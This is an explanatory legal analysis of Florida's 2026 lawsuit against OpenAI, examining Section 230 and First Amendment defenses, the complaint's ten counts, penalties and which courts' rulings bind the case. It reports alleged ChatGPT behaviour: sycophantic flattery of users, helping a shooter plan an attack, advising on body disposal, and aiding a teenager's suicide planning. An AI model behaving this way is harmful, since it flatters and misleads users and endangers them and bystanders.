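# Section 230 and First Amendment Defenses in Florida's Suit Against OpenAI

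## The lawsuit and the two defenses in outline

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida was the first state to sue the company over ChatGPT's alleged failings, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) mainly accuses OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT to families as safe and reliable while knowing it was not. The state blames the chatbot for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicide, addicting teenagers and weakening users' thinking, and it accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without their parents' consent. In one of the shootings, at Florida State University in April 2025, a gunman who had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack killed two people. State prosecutors opened a separate criminal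 investigation after reading his chat logs, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

The suit makes ten claims under Florida law, four of them under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's general consumer law. Uthmeier's office wants damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of FDUTPA, and permanent court orders that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data on children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting their consent. Uthmeier has said the penalties could reach billions of dollars. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into its products, including a tool that predicts a user's age. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September 2026,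 as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Later that month, the state asked for limits on new models and on minors' use of ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

Two defenses could end some or all of these claims before a jury hears any evidence. Section 230, a federal provision enacted in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing protected speech. Neither defense requires OpenAI to prove that ChatGPT is safe. Both depend heavily on how courts classify a chatbot's answer and who they decide created it.

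### Section 230 and the rulings behind it

Subsection (c)(1), the operative sentence of the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars treating a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

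Together, the two passages protect a service from liability for other people's words but not for its own. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares legal analysis for Congress, likewise reads the immunity as not covering content that a provider developed itself. The phrase "in whole or in part" means that two parties can be responsible for the same sentence, and a company that shares the responsibility cannot easily describe the sentence as someone else's.

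If Section 230 covers ChatGPT's answers, a state attorney general who sues over them under state law is in the same position as a private plaintiff. Subsection (e)(3) forbids any state-law claim that is inconsistent with Section 230. Congress made exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and a few other fields, but not for consumer protection.

Congress passed Section 230 after two New York courts had reached opposite results about online message boards. In the earlier case, *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), the operators of an electronic newsletter sued CompuServe, an early online service, over statements in a rival publication that CompuServe carried. Judge Leisure ruled for CompuServe. An outside company managed the forum where the publication appeared, and CompuServe had no chance to review the material before it went up. The judge compared the service to a library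 or a newsstand, which is liable for a libel on its shelves only if it knew or had reason to know of it. *The CompuServe Case* (Godwin, 1992) explains that the rule exists because booksellers who were liable for every book would have to read them all, and many would stock fewer titles or leave the trade.

Prodigy, a competitor of CompuServe, had taken a different approach. It advertised itself as a family service, ran software that screened postings for offensive language, and let volunteers and contractors known as board leaders delete messages. When a user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Ain held that Prodigy had a publisher's liability for what its users wrote. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. Ain agreed that message boards should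 generally be treated like bookstores, but thought that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control had made it an exception.

The two rulings discouraged online services from moderating. A service that ignored its message boards would usually escape liability, while one that tried to clean them up could be liable for what it missed. Congress passed Section 230 to undo *Stratton Oakmont*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. The statute's stated policies include removing disincentives to blocking and filtering technology and preserving a free market for internet services without federal or state regulation. The first aim would justify quite a narrow shield for services that moderate, but the second supports a much wider one.

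The court in the first major appeal adopted the wider reading. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) posted advertisements for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and gave the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. By the end of the month, Zeran was getting an abusive call roughly every two minutes. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but more postings appeared, and he sued the company for acting too slowly. His lawyers argued that Section 230 ruled out only a publisher's strict liability, and that a distributor, like the bookseller in *Cubby*, was still liable for a libel it knew about.

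Judge Wilkinson, writing for a unanimous federal appeals panel in *Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated* (1997), rejected the argument. He wrote that distributor liability is one kind of publisher liability, because a service that receives a complaint must decide whether to keep, edit or remove the posting, and those are a publisher's decisions. He also worried that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would have to make a legal judgment on every complaint and would find it safest to delete whatever anyone objected to. Section 230 therefore barred suits over a service's choices about "whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content".

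Courts across the country followed *Zeran*, according to Carome, Jain and Coleman (2010). Two of those three lawyers had represented AOL in the case, but the point is hardly controversial. The decision established the broad Section 230 protection that social media companies later relied on. That breadth concerns what counts as publishing, but Wilkinson assumed that a third party had written the offending messages, and he stressed that the writer would still be liable. A suit over a chatbot's answer has no obvious equivalent of that third party.

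### Why a civil suit raises a free speech question

The First Amendment restrains government, but it can also protect a defendant whom a private person sues for libel or negligence. The Supreme Court explained why in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to L. B. Sullivan, a Montgomery city commissioner, over errors in a civil rights advertisement the newspaper printed. The state's highest court had reasoned that the Constitution limits only state action, and that a private libel suit involves none. The Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that a state acts when a court applies its law and orders a defendant to pay, even in a private suit. It also required public officials who sue for libel over their official conduct to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

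Since then, a defendant in an ordinary tort case has been able to argue that liability itself would violate the Constitution. State action is even easier to argue in Florida's suit, because the state is the plaintiff and seeks penalties among other relief. In *Zeran*, Wilkinson similarly wrote that Congress had seen tort liability for other people's messages as another form of government regulation of speech. Both defenses address that concern, and *Cubby* shows that courts had used the First Amendment to protect online services before Section 230 existed.

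Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, concluded that if Congress repealed the statute, the First Amendment might still block some claims over a service's decisions to host or restrict speech, but would probably protect less than Section 230 does now. The Constitution has never protected all speech equally. A state may punish fraud, for example, and may stop advertising that misleads consumers, and several of Florida's counts accuse OpenAI of such advertising.

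The two defenses are also in tension. Section 230 would require OpenAI to argue that the information in ChatGPT's answers came from somebody else, while its most natural First Amendment argument is that the answers are its own speech or speech that its users have a right to receive. These arguments are not strictly inconsistent, since the First Amendment also covers people who pass on what others have written, and a defendant may plead inconsistent arguments in the alternative anyway. But the more OpenAI emphasizes its editorial choices in shaping ChatGPT's answers, the more easily Florida can argue that the company was responsible "in part" for creating them.

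### How ChatGPT produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program whose behavior depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, OpenAI's software gives the model vast amounts of text with the next fragment hidden and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts such fragments well. People then rate or write sample answers, and further adjustment makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. When a user types a message, called a prompt, the software sends it to the model along with the earlier conversation, any details ChatGPT's memory feature has saved about the user, and instructions from OpenAI. The model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer, called the output, is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce different wording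 each time. Most answers are not copies of any stored document, but models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. Newer versions of ChatGPT can also search the web and quote or summarize what they find.

Several parties thus contribute to an output. The user supplies the request and sometimes most of the facts. Millions of other people wrote the training text. OpenAI chose the data, directed the training and wrote the standing instructions, but no employee composed or read the sentence that reached the user. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma says that immunity often survives when an AI system extracts quotations or snippets as a search engine does, but that chatbots generate new text for each user, which looks far more like authorship. After the Florida attorney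 general announced the investigation into the university shooting, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that ChatGPT had given factual answers with information available from public sources on the internet. That may well be accurate, and it could matter a good deal to whether ChatGPT caused any harm. It does not settle who provided the sentences, because an encyclopedia author also works from public sources and still writes the text.

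### What a motion to dismiss decides

Both defenses can come up in a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a claim at the start because it would fail in law even if the alleged facts were true. The judge assumes those facts are true, so nobody testifies and the judge does not decide whether ChatGPT encouraged a suicide or whether Altman overruled his safety staff. The judge does not have to accept the plaintiff's legal labels, such as the assertion that ChatGPT is a "product". *Zeran* ended at a similar stage, when AOL won a judgment on the pleadings, a closely related procedure that comes after the defendant has filed an answer. The appeals court took Zeran's account of the facts as true.

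Florida's rules make early dismissal under Section 230 somewhat harder. Section 230 is an affirmative defense, which the defendant must raise and prove, and a Florida state judge can dismiss a claim on that basis only if the complaint itself shows that the defense applies. Uthmeier's office described ChatGPT as a system that "generates unique responses based on its training". A judge would have to accept that description as true at this stage, and it does little to help OpenAI show that the words came from someone else. The judge would still have to decide, as a question of law, whether generating a response this way counts as creating or developing information.

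OpenAI is already using this procedure in three private suits over the university shooting. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss them, arguing that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal misuses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The widow of one victim has told the court that the First Amendment cannot protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

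A judge who denies a motion to dismiss has held only that the claim could succeed. The parties then exchange evidence, and the defendant can raise the same defense again with a fuller record. A judge who grants the motion may dismiss one count and leave the others, and will often let the plaintiff rewrite the dismissed count.

A court must first decide whether each of Florida's counts attacks ChatGPT's answers, the product's design, or OpenAI's own advertising, and which earlier rulings bind it. It would then turn to Section 230, because judges prefer to settle a case on a statute before they reach the Constitution. Under Section 230, the court must decide who provided ChatGPT's words, and whether the claims about design, warnings and advertising concern OpenAI's own conduct rather than those words. For any claim that survives, the court must decide whether the First Amendment protects a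 chatbot's answers as speech, and when speech that helps someone commit violence or self-harm loses that protection. The state's request for limits on new models and on minors' use raises a separate speech problem, because a judge could grant it before any trial. If both defenses fail, OpenAI can still argue, like any other defendant, that it owed no legal duty or that ChatGPT did not cause the harm.

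## What each count of Florida's complaint attacks

Uthmeier's office filed its 83-page complaint against Altman and five OpenAI companies in the circuit court of Highlands County, in central Florida. The first page shows a screenshot from OpenAI's information on parental controls with the words "Built with safety in mind", under which the state's lawyers wrote "Not so", according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

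Each of the ten counts incorporates the same 171 opening paragraphs, so a judge would have to work out which facts support which claim. The allegations concern four kinds of conduct: ChatGPT's answers to users, OpenAI's design of ChatGPT, public statements by OpenAI and Altman, and the company's collection of children's data. Because Section 230 and the First Amendment concern information and speech, they are most useful to OpenAI against a claim over ChatGPT's answers and least useful against a claim over data collection.

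### The conduct alleged

Some of the allegations concern ChatGPT's answers. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, Phoenix Ikner asked ChatGPT before the Florida State University shooting how many people he would have to kill to become notorious. ChatGPT's answer described what would draw national coverage even with fewer victims. ChatGPT also allegedly told him when the student union was busy. Minutes before the shooting, which also injured six people, it explained how his handgun worked. The complaint cites a widow's lawsuit for most of these exchanges. OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

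The state's lawyers also describe the 2026 killings of two University of South Florida graduate students, Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon, in which ChatGPT allegedly gave advice on disposing of bodies. They blame ChatGPT for several suicides. Adam Raine, who was 16, died after long conversations in which it allegedly helped him plan his death and wrote his suicide note. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died after it allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax.

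Uthmeier's office expressly places only two of the violent incidents in Florida, the campus shooting and the University of South Florida killings. Others took place in Maine, Las Vegas and British Columbia. The negligence and product liability counts rest on harm in Florida, so these two incidents, in which four people died, matter more to those counts than the others. The other incidents could still help show what OpenAI knew.

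The state uses its allegations about design to explain why ChatGPT produces such answers. Its main example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. OpenAI allegedly built ChatGPT this way to prolong conversations, which supply training data and help sell subscriptions. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. It also objects to ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language, and to a memory feature that was on by default. One user, Allan Brooks, became convinced over several weeks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

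Some of this is hard for OpenAI to deny, because the company has admitted that GPT-4o, released in 2024, "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Raine, Nelson and Brooks all used GPT-4o. But the state does not list Ikner, or the man it links to the University of South Florida killings, among the people who used that model, so the rushed launch may add little to the part of the case most clearly about Florida.

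The state also cites research on addiction, loneliness and cognitive decline. Much of the work on teenagers covers AI companions and chatbots in general, but a four-week MIT Media Lab study examined ChatGPT itself. It found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, though loneliness may have led them to use it more.

The design case also concerns children. Uthmeier's office alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check a user's age at all, and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. OpenAI introduced some parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if a family links the child's account to a parent's, and even then parents get alerts only in "limited situations". OpenAI's public response to the suit, which cited its age-prediction tool, contradicts at least part of this account. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss would have to accept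 the state's version. At trial, the tool would be evidence that OpenAI took some care.

OpenAI's public statements are a separate matter, because nobody disputes who made them. The company posted that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and described safety as core to its mission. It ran advertisements in which families used ChatGPT to manage a 2,000-acre farm and a tamale business. The state says these advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Altman also promoted one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Uthmeier's office contrasts these statements with the company's internal conduct. For example, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, but allegedly provided 1% to 2%.

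The state's evidence that OpenAI knew of the dangers includes the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". The warning shows that OpenAI knew of the risk, but publishing it makes the company harder to accuse of hiding it, even if few parents read technical reports.

The claim about children's data is much narrower. It uses the standard in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires some online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state, and that OpenAI starts collecting their data with the first message, before anyone creates an account or sees the terms of service. COPPA applies to services directed to children and to operators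 with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's information. The state infers that knowledge largely from widespread reporting that children use ChatGPT. OpenAI is likely to attack this inference, since a company can know that some of its users are children without knowing which ones.

### The ten counts

The table gives the elements mainly as the state's lawyers pleaded them. Every count except Count IX is against all the defendants.

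| Count | Legal basis | What the state must prove | Conduct attacked | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | FDUTPA, unfair practices | A practice that offends public policy and is unethical or substantially injures consumers | Mainly design: weak age checks, features that encourage compulsive use, poor testing, easy access to harmful answers | Civil penalties, damages, restitution, court orders |
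| II | FDUTPA, unconscionable practices | Consumers had no meaningful choice, and the terms unreasonably favored OpenAI | Nearly the same list as Count I, plus take-it-or-leave-it terms of use | Same as Count I |
| III | FDUTPA, deceptive practices | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | Public statements about safety, testing and ability; missing warnings; ChatGPT's humanlike manner | Same as Count I |
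| IV | FDUTPA, unfair practices, with COPPA as the standard | Collection of data from children under 13 without the required notice and consent | Data collection | Same as Count I |
| V | Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, and foreseeable harm as a result | Design, testing and missing warnings | Damages |
| VI | Gross negligence | The elements of Count V, plus conscious disregard of an exceptional danger | The same, especially the launch of GPT-4o | Damages, possibly punitive |
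| VII | Strict liability, design defect | ChatGPT is a product, and its unreasonably dangerous design caused harm | Design | Damages, possibly punitive |
| VIII | Strict liability, failure to warn | ChatGPT is a product, and harm resulted because OpenAI did not adequately warn of its dangers | Missing warnings | Damages, possibly punitive |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation (OpenAI only) | A false and important statement, made to attract users, who relied on it and suffered harm | The claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Damages |
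| X | Public nuisance | Unreasonable conduct that harms public health or rights the whole community shares | Everything in Counts I to IX | Money and court orders to end the nuisance |

Florida's complaint uses ChatGPT's answers as evidence that the product's design was dangerous, that OpenAI should have warned people, or that its advertising was false, but no count attacks the answers alone.

The shooting and the suicides matter most to Counts V to VIII, which require the state to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused harm, and to the nuisance count, which repeats all the others. They also support the claim of substantial injury in Count I, though FDUTPA excludes claims for personal injury or death, which limits their use there. Counts III and IX depend on them less. A death after a conversation with ChatGPT is evidence that a promise of safety was false, but the state could try to prove that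 in other ways, such as by testing what ChatGPT tells a user who claims to be 13. Count IV does not depend on the incidents. A ruling that OpenAI is not liable for any particular conversation could therefore end much of the case but leave the claims over advertising and data.

The state's September request for limits on new models is part of the same case, as Rohrer (2026) reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. Those limits would be a much more drastic remedy than the permanent orders the state requested in June, which mainly target misleading statements, missing warnings and the collection of children's data.

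### FDUTPA's tests for deception and unfairness

The four FDUTPA counts are safer for the state than the product liability counts because they do not require ChatGPT to be a product. FDUTPA covers trade in "any good or service", according to the text published by the Florida Senate. Counts VII and VIII fail if ChatGPT is only a service, and the state's lawyers call it both a product and an online service. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* described the product liability theory as the most consequential part of the suit, which may be right about its effect on the industry if the theory succeeds.

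The state relies on *PNR, Inc. v. Beacon Property Management, Inc.* (2003), in which the Florida Supreme Court defined deception as a "representation, omission, or practice" likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to that consumer's detriment. A federal appeals court has read this to require probable, not just possible, deception, as Weiss and Czodli explain in *A Confusing Split Over 'Reasonable Consumer' In Fla. Courts*. They also report that courts disagree about whether the judge or the jury decides what would mislead a reasonable consumer. If the judge decides, OpenAI has a better chance of ending Count III early.

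Under Count III, the state does not have to show that any particular parent believed the advertising, because FDUTPA requires no proof of a consumer's actual reliance, according to Jimerson Firm's *How to Prove a FDUTPA Claim and What Remedies Are Available* (2017). Count IX does require reliance, so the same statement about teenagers is harder to attack there. Fraud also ordinarily requires that the speaker know the statement is false or not care whether it is true, but the state pleads only that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers.

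A parent could reasonably read "helps keep teens safe by default" as a factual claim about how the product works, although OpenAI can respond that "helps" is not a guarantee. OpenAI's description of safety as core to its mission is vaguer, and a court may treat it as an aspiration that no reasonable consumer would rely on. The state's strongest argument about such general statements is probably that OpenAI made them while omitting specific dangers it knew about.

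A practice can be unfair without being deceptive, though Florida courts have usually found violations where there was a large element of deception, according to The Florida Bar. The courts have used two tests for unfairness. Under the older test, from *PNR*, a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or "substantially injurious to consumers". In *Porsche Cars North America, Inc. vs. Peter Diamond* (2014), a state appeals court instead required a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The older test still predominated between 2014 and 2020, according to Carlton Fields' *Why Fla. Courts Are Split on Unfairness*. Uthmeier's office pleaded unfairness under both tests.

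The choice between the tests could greatly affect Count I. In the Porsche case, car owners sued over a risk of theft, and the trial judge held that it didn't matter what each buyer already knew about that risk. JD Supra's *Florida Court Reverses Class Certification* explains that the appeals court disagreed because a buyer who knows of a danger may be able to avoid it. OpenAI could similarly argue that many adults know chatbots make mistakes. That argument is weaker for a 12-year-old, or for a user whose judgment was already failing. The newer test also allows OpenAI to cite ChatGPT's benefits to its millions of users in Florida. The shooting fits Count I poorly because the newer test concerns injury to consumers, and the people Ikner shot were bystanders.

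Count II looks weaker than the other FDUTPA counts. The state quotes a contract-law definition of unconscionability, which requires both a lack of meaningful choice and unreasonably one-sided terms. ChatGPT's terms of use are plausibly take-it-or-leave-it. But to show that they were one-sided, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about safety and did not build adequate safeguards, and neither of those is a contract term.

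### How the civil penalties add up

The 2026 text of FDUTPA still sets a $10,000 maximum for each willful violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Florida Statutes § 501.2075* (2026). Willful violations include those where the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The maximum rises to $15,000 when the conduct victimizes people aged 60 or over or people with certain disabilities, which can include a serious psychological disorder. Some of the users in the complaint could fit that description, but the state asked only for the $10,000 penalty.

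The total depends mostly on what counts as one violation. Suppose a court found that OpenAI had unlawfully collected data from 20,000 Florida children, a hypothetical number. If the court counted each child as one violation, the maximum would be 20,000 × $10,000, or $200 million. If each child had 50 conversations and the court counted every conversation, there would be 1 million violations and a maximum of $10 billion. If the court treated the whole data policy as a single violation, the maximum would be $10,000.

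The penalty provision has no rule for choosing among these methods. Elsewhere in the same law, the legislature made discrimination by a cable or video company against each individual a separate violation, which shows it could have written a counting rule here. Florida's Supreme Court has held that FDUTPA applies even to "a single party, a single transaction, or a single practice", as Judge Farmer noted when *PNR* returned to the lower appeals court. This helps the state argue that each transaction can be a violation, but the holding concerned private suits and did not settle how to count penalties. At the maximum of $10,000 per violation, a billion dollars in penalties would require 100,000 violations. Uthmeier's talk of billions therefore assumes that a court would count by user, conversation or advertisement. Even then, the judge could award less.

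### The same facts as bad output or bad design

Count VII shows why the state wrote so much about design. The state could have based a claim on ChatGPT's answers, arguing that they helped Ikner kill people by telling him when the student union was busy and how his gun worked. OpenAI would respond that the facts came from public sources, which leads to a Section 230 argument, and that factual answers are protected speech.

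The state alleges that OpenAI released a chatbot that prolongs conversations and seldom refuses, without testing it properly. In Count VII, it alleges that an ordinary consumer would not expect the chatbot to volunteer suggestions about violence or self-harm. On this theory, Ikner's conversation is an example of what a defective product does. OpenAI made the relevant design choices before Ikner typed anything, so it cannot easily attribute them to him or to the people who wrote the training text. A design claim also covers every user at once, whereas a claim over particular answers would have to proceed one conversation at a time.

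However the claim is labeled, it still depends on ChatGPT's output. The alleged defect is largely that ChatGPT gives dangerous answers, and a chatbot with the same design but harmless answers would not have helped Ikner. A judge might therefore ask whether OpenAI could have fixed the problem without changing what ChatGPT tells people. OpenAI could have checked ages or required parents to link their accounts without changing the answers, but making ChatGPT less flattering or having it refuse more questions about guns and crowds would change them.

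The state also has trouble describing the safer product that OpenAI should have built. In Count VII, it proposes a chatbot "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint", which is not very specific. It also says that OpenAI should have done more safety testing and kept its safety teams, which might have revealed a better design but does not describe one.

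## Which court decides, and whose rulings bind it

### Removal to federal court and remand

Florida's case against OpenAI is back in the circuit court of Highlands County, where it began, after about ten weeks in federal court. Highlands is one of three counties in the Tenth Judicial Circuit. The state could probably have sued in many other counties, since ChatGPT has users all over Florida. The Attorney General's Office justified its choice by alleging that the claims arose in Highlands County, where thousands of people use ChatGPT.

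OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A defendant can make this move, called removal, if the plaintiff could have filed the case in federal court. Companies often remove cases on the ground that the two sides are citizens of different states. But a state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI had to show that at least one of Florida's claims arose under federal law.

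Section 230 and the First Amendment are both federal law, but OpenAI could not use either defense to move the case to federal court. Under a rule that the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1908), the federal question must be part of the plaintiff's own claim, so an anticipated defense is not enough. OpenAI relied on Count IV, which accuses it of collecting children's data without the notice and consent that COPPA requires. It argued that this count arose under federal law despite its FDUTPA label, and that applying COPPA to AI services was a novel question. If Count IV belonged in federal court, that court could also hear the other nine counts.

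Uthmeier's office had expected an attempt to move the case to federal court. In the complaint, it disclaimed any federal claim and said it cited federal statutes only as evidence of public policy and standards of conduct. COPPA lets a state attorney general sue under it, but only in federal court. Pleading the same conduct under FDUTPA was a way to use COPPA's standard without giving up a state judge and jury. On July 10, the state asked for a remand, an order sending the case back to state court. It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026).

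Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* that the case had gone to Judge Cannon. Federal judges rarely accept a claim created by state law. They ask whether the claim necessarily raises a federal issue, whether the parties really dispute it, whether it is substantial, and whether a federal court could decide it without upsetting the balance between federal and state courts. A federal issue alone is not enough, as a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in *Aaron J. West, M.D., P.A. v. Drago* (2025).

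OpenAI had a decent argument on the first part of that test, because Count IV is hard to prove without deciding what COPPA requires. The third part was probably harder to meet. The Supreme Court said in *Gunn v. Minton* (2013) that an issue is substantial if it matters to the federal system as a whole, not just to the parties. The same question had recently come up in New York's suit against the insurer Allstate over a data breach, which cited violations of federal law. A magistrate judge concluded that the case did not belong in federal court, according to Duane Morris' *New York State Court of Mind* (2025).

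Cannon reached the same result in September. She found that the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Complete preemption, which is rare, occurs when Congress has replaced state law so thoroughly that courts treat a claim pleaded under state law as a federal one. Section 230 involves ordinary preemption, which gives a defendant an argument against a state claim but leaves the claim in state court.

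The remand did not decide whether OpenAI broke any law or whether its defenses work. It nearly settles which court will hear the case, because federal law generally forbids appeals from remand orders based on a lack of jurisdiction. OpenAI could try again to move the case to federal court if the state added a federal claim, but Uthmeier has no obvious reason to add one. New Mexico also kept its case against Meta out of federal court, and by August 2026 it had won a $375 million jury penalty and a further $567 million order to abate a public nuisance, Tom's Hardware reported.

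### The state docket since the remand

In the next reported step, the state asked the Highlands County judge for a temporary injunction on September 28, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists no later event in the case (No. 26000295GCAXMX). That is weak evidence that nothing has happened, since the same timeline also omits the removal and the remand. There are also no news reports of an answer, a motion to dismiss or a ruling by the Highlands County judge.

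As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have pleaded Section 230 or the First Amendment in this case, though it may have filed something that no one has reported. Its motions in the private suits over the Florida State University shooting are the best available guide to what it will argue. But those suits are in federal court, and raising a defense there does not raise it in the Highlands County case.

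### Which rulings bind the Highlands County judge

A Florida trial judge must follow the U.S. Supreme Court on federal law, which governs both of OpenAI's main defenses. The Court has decided many First Amendment cases but has given almost no guidance on what Section 230 protects. It took up that question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a suit over YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos, but decided the case without answering it.

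The judge must also follow the Florida Supreme Court and, below it, the state's six district courts of appeal. Highlands County has belonged to the Sixth District since that court opened in January 2023. The Florida Supreme Court confirmed in *Pardo v. State* (1992) that if a judge's own district has not ruled on a point, a decision by any other district binds the judge, unless the districts disagree. For example, the Fourth District held in *Medytox Solutions v. Investorshub.com* (2014) that Section 230 bars injunctions as well as damages when a website declines to remove a user's post. The Highlands County judge must accept that holding until the Sixth District or a higher court rejects it, though it helps OpenAI only if ChatGPT's answers count as someone else's information.

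The same hierarchy affects Count I. The older, looser test for unfairness comes from the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *PNR*, and the stricter one from the Third District's decision in the Porsche case. If the two conflict, the judge has to use the older test, which favors the state. OpenAI can reply that the court in *PNR* was deciding a different issue and never had to choose between the two tests.

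Rulings by federal courts other than the U.S. Supreme Court may persuade the state judge but do not bind him or her. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, binds federal trial judges in Florida, but a state judge may disagree with it even about the meaning of a federal statute. The judge may also reject *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 ruling on chatbots and free speech by a federal trial judge in Florida, and decisions by California's state or federal courts. Federal rulings carry more weight on the counts under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), because the Florida legislature told courts to give "great weight" to federal interpretations of the similar federal law.

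No court that binds the Highlands County judge appears to have decided whether Section 230 or the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers. The closest binding decision is 25 years old and concerns chat rooms, so nonbinding rulings are likely to matter a lot.

### *Doe v. America Online*

In 1997 a Florida mother sued AOL and Richard Lee Russell. She alleged that Russell had lured her 11-year-old son and two other boys into sexual acts, recorded them, and used AOL's chat rooms to market the photographs and videotapes. She also alleged that AOL had received complaints about Russell but neither warned him nor suspended his account, although its terms of service allowed it to do so. She accused the company of negligence and of violating Florida's criminal laws on obscene material. She did not allege that Russell had sent the images themselves through AOL.

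The trial judge dismissed the claims against AOL under Section 230, and the Florida Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three in *Doe v. America Online* (2001). The majority adopted the reasoning of *Zeran* and held that Section 230 overrides any Florida law that would make a company pay for failing to act on a harmful message it knew about.

Justice Lewis, who wrote the *PNR* opinion two years later, dissented with two colleagues. He accepted the argument about distributors that *Zeran* had rejected. Congress had wanted to encourage services to police themselves, and Lewis saw no sense in giving the same protection to a company that allegedly knew a child abuser was using its service and did nothing.

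*Doe* helps OpenAI on the question of publisher treatment. The mother had sued for negligence, not libel, but the court considered what AOL had allegedly failed to do rather than how she labeled the claim. Her allegation that AOL knew about Russell made no difference. Much of Florida's complaint is about what OpenAI knew. If Section 230 covers ChatGPT's answers, the state will find it hard to overcome that defense by proving OpenAI's knowledge.

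However, Russell wrote his own messages. Nobody suggested that AOL had helped to write them, so the Florida Supreme Court had no reason to consider when a company becomes responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information. *Doe* therefore leaves the Highlands County judge free to hold that OpenAI is an information content provider. If the judge does, a broad reading of publisher treatment will not protect OpenAI.

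The state could also ask the Florida Supreme Court to overrule *Doe* and adopt Lewis's view. None of the seven justices who decided the case is still on the court, and in *State v. Poole* (2020) their successors said they would abandon precedents they considered clearly erroneous. But the state would have to wait for an appeal, and overruling *Doe* would help little if the state can already show that OpenAI created the answers.

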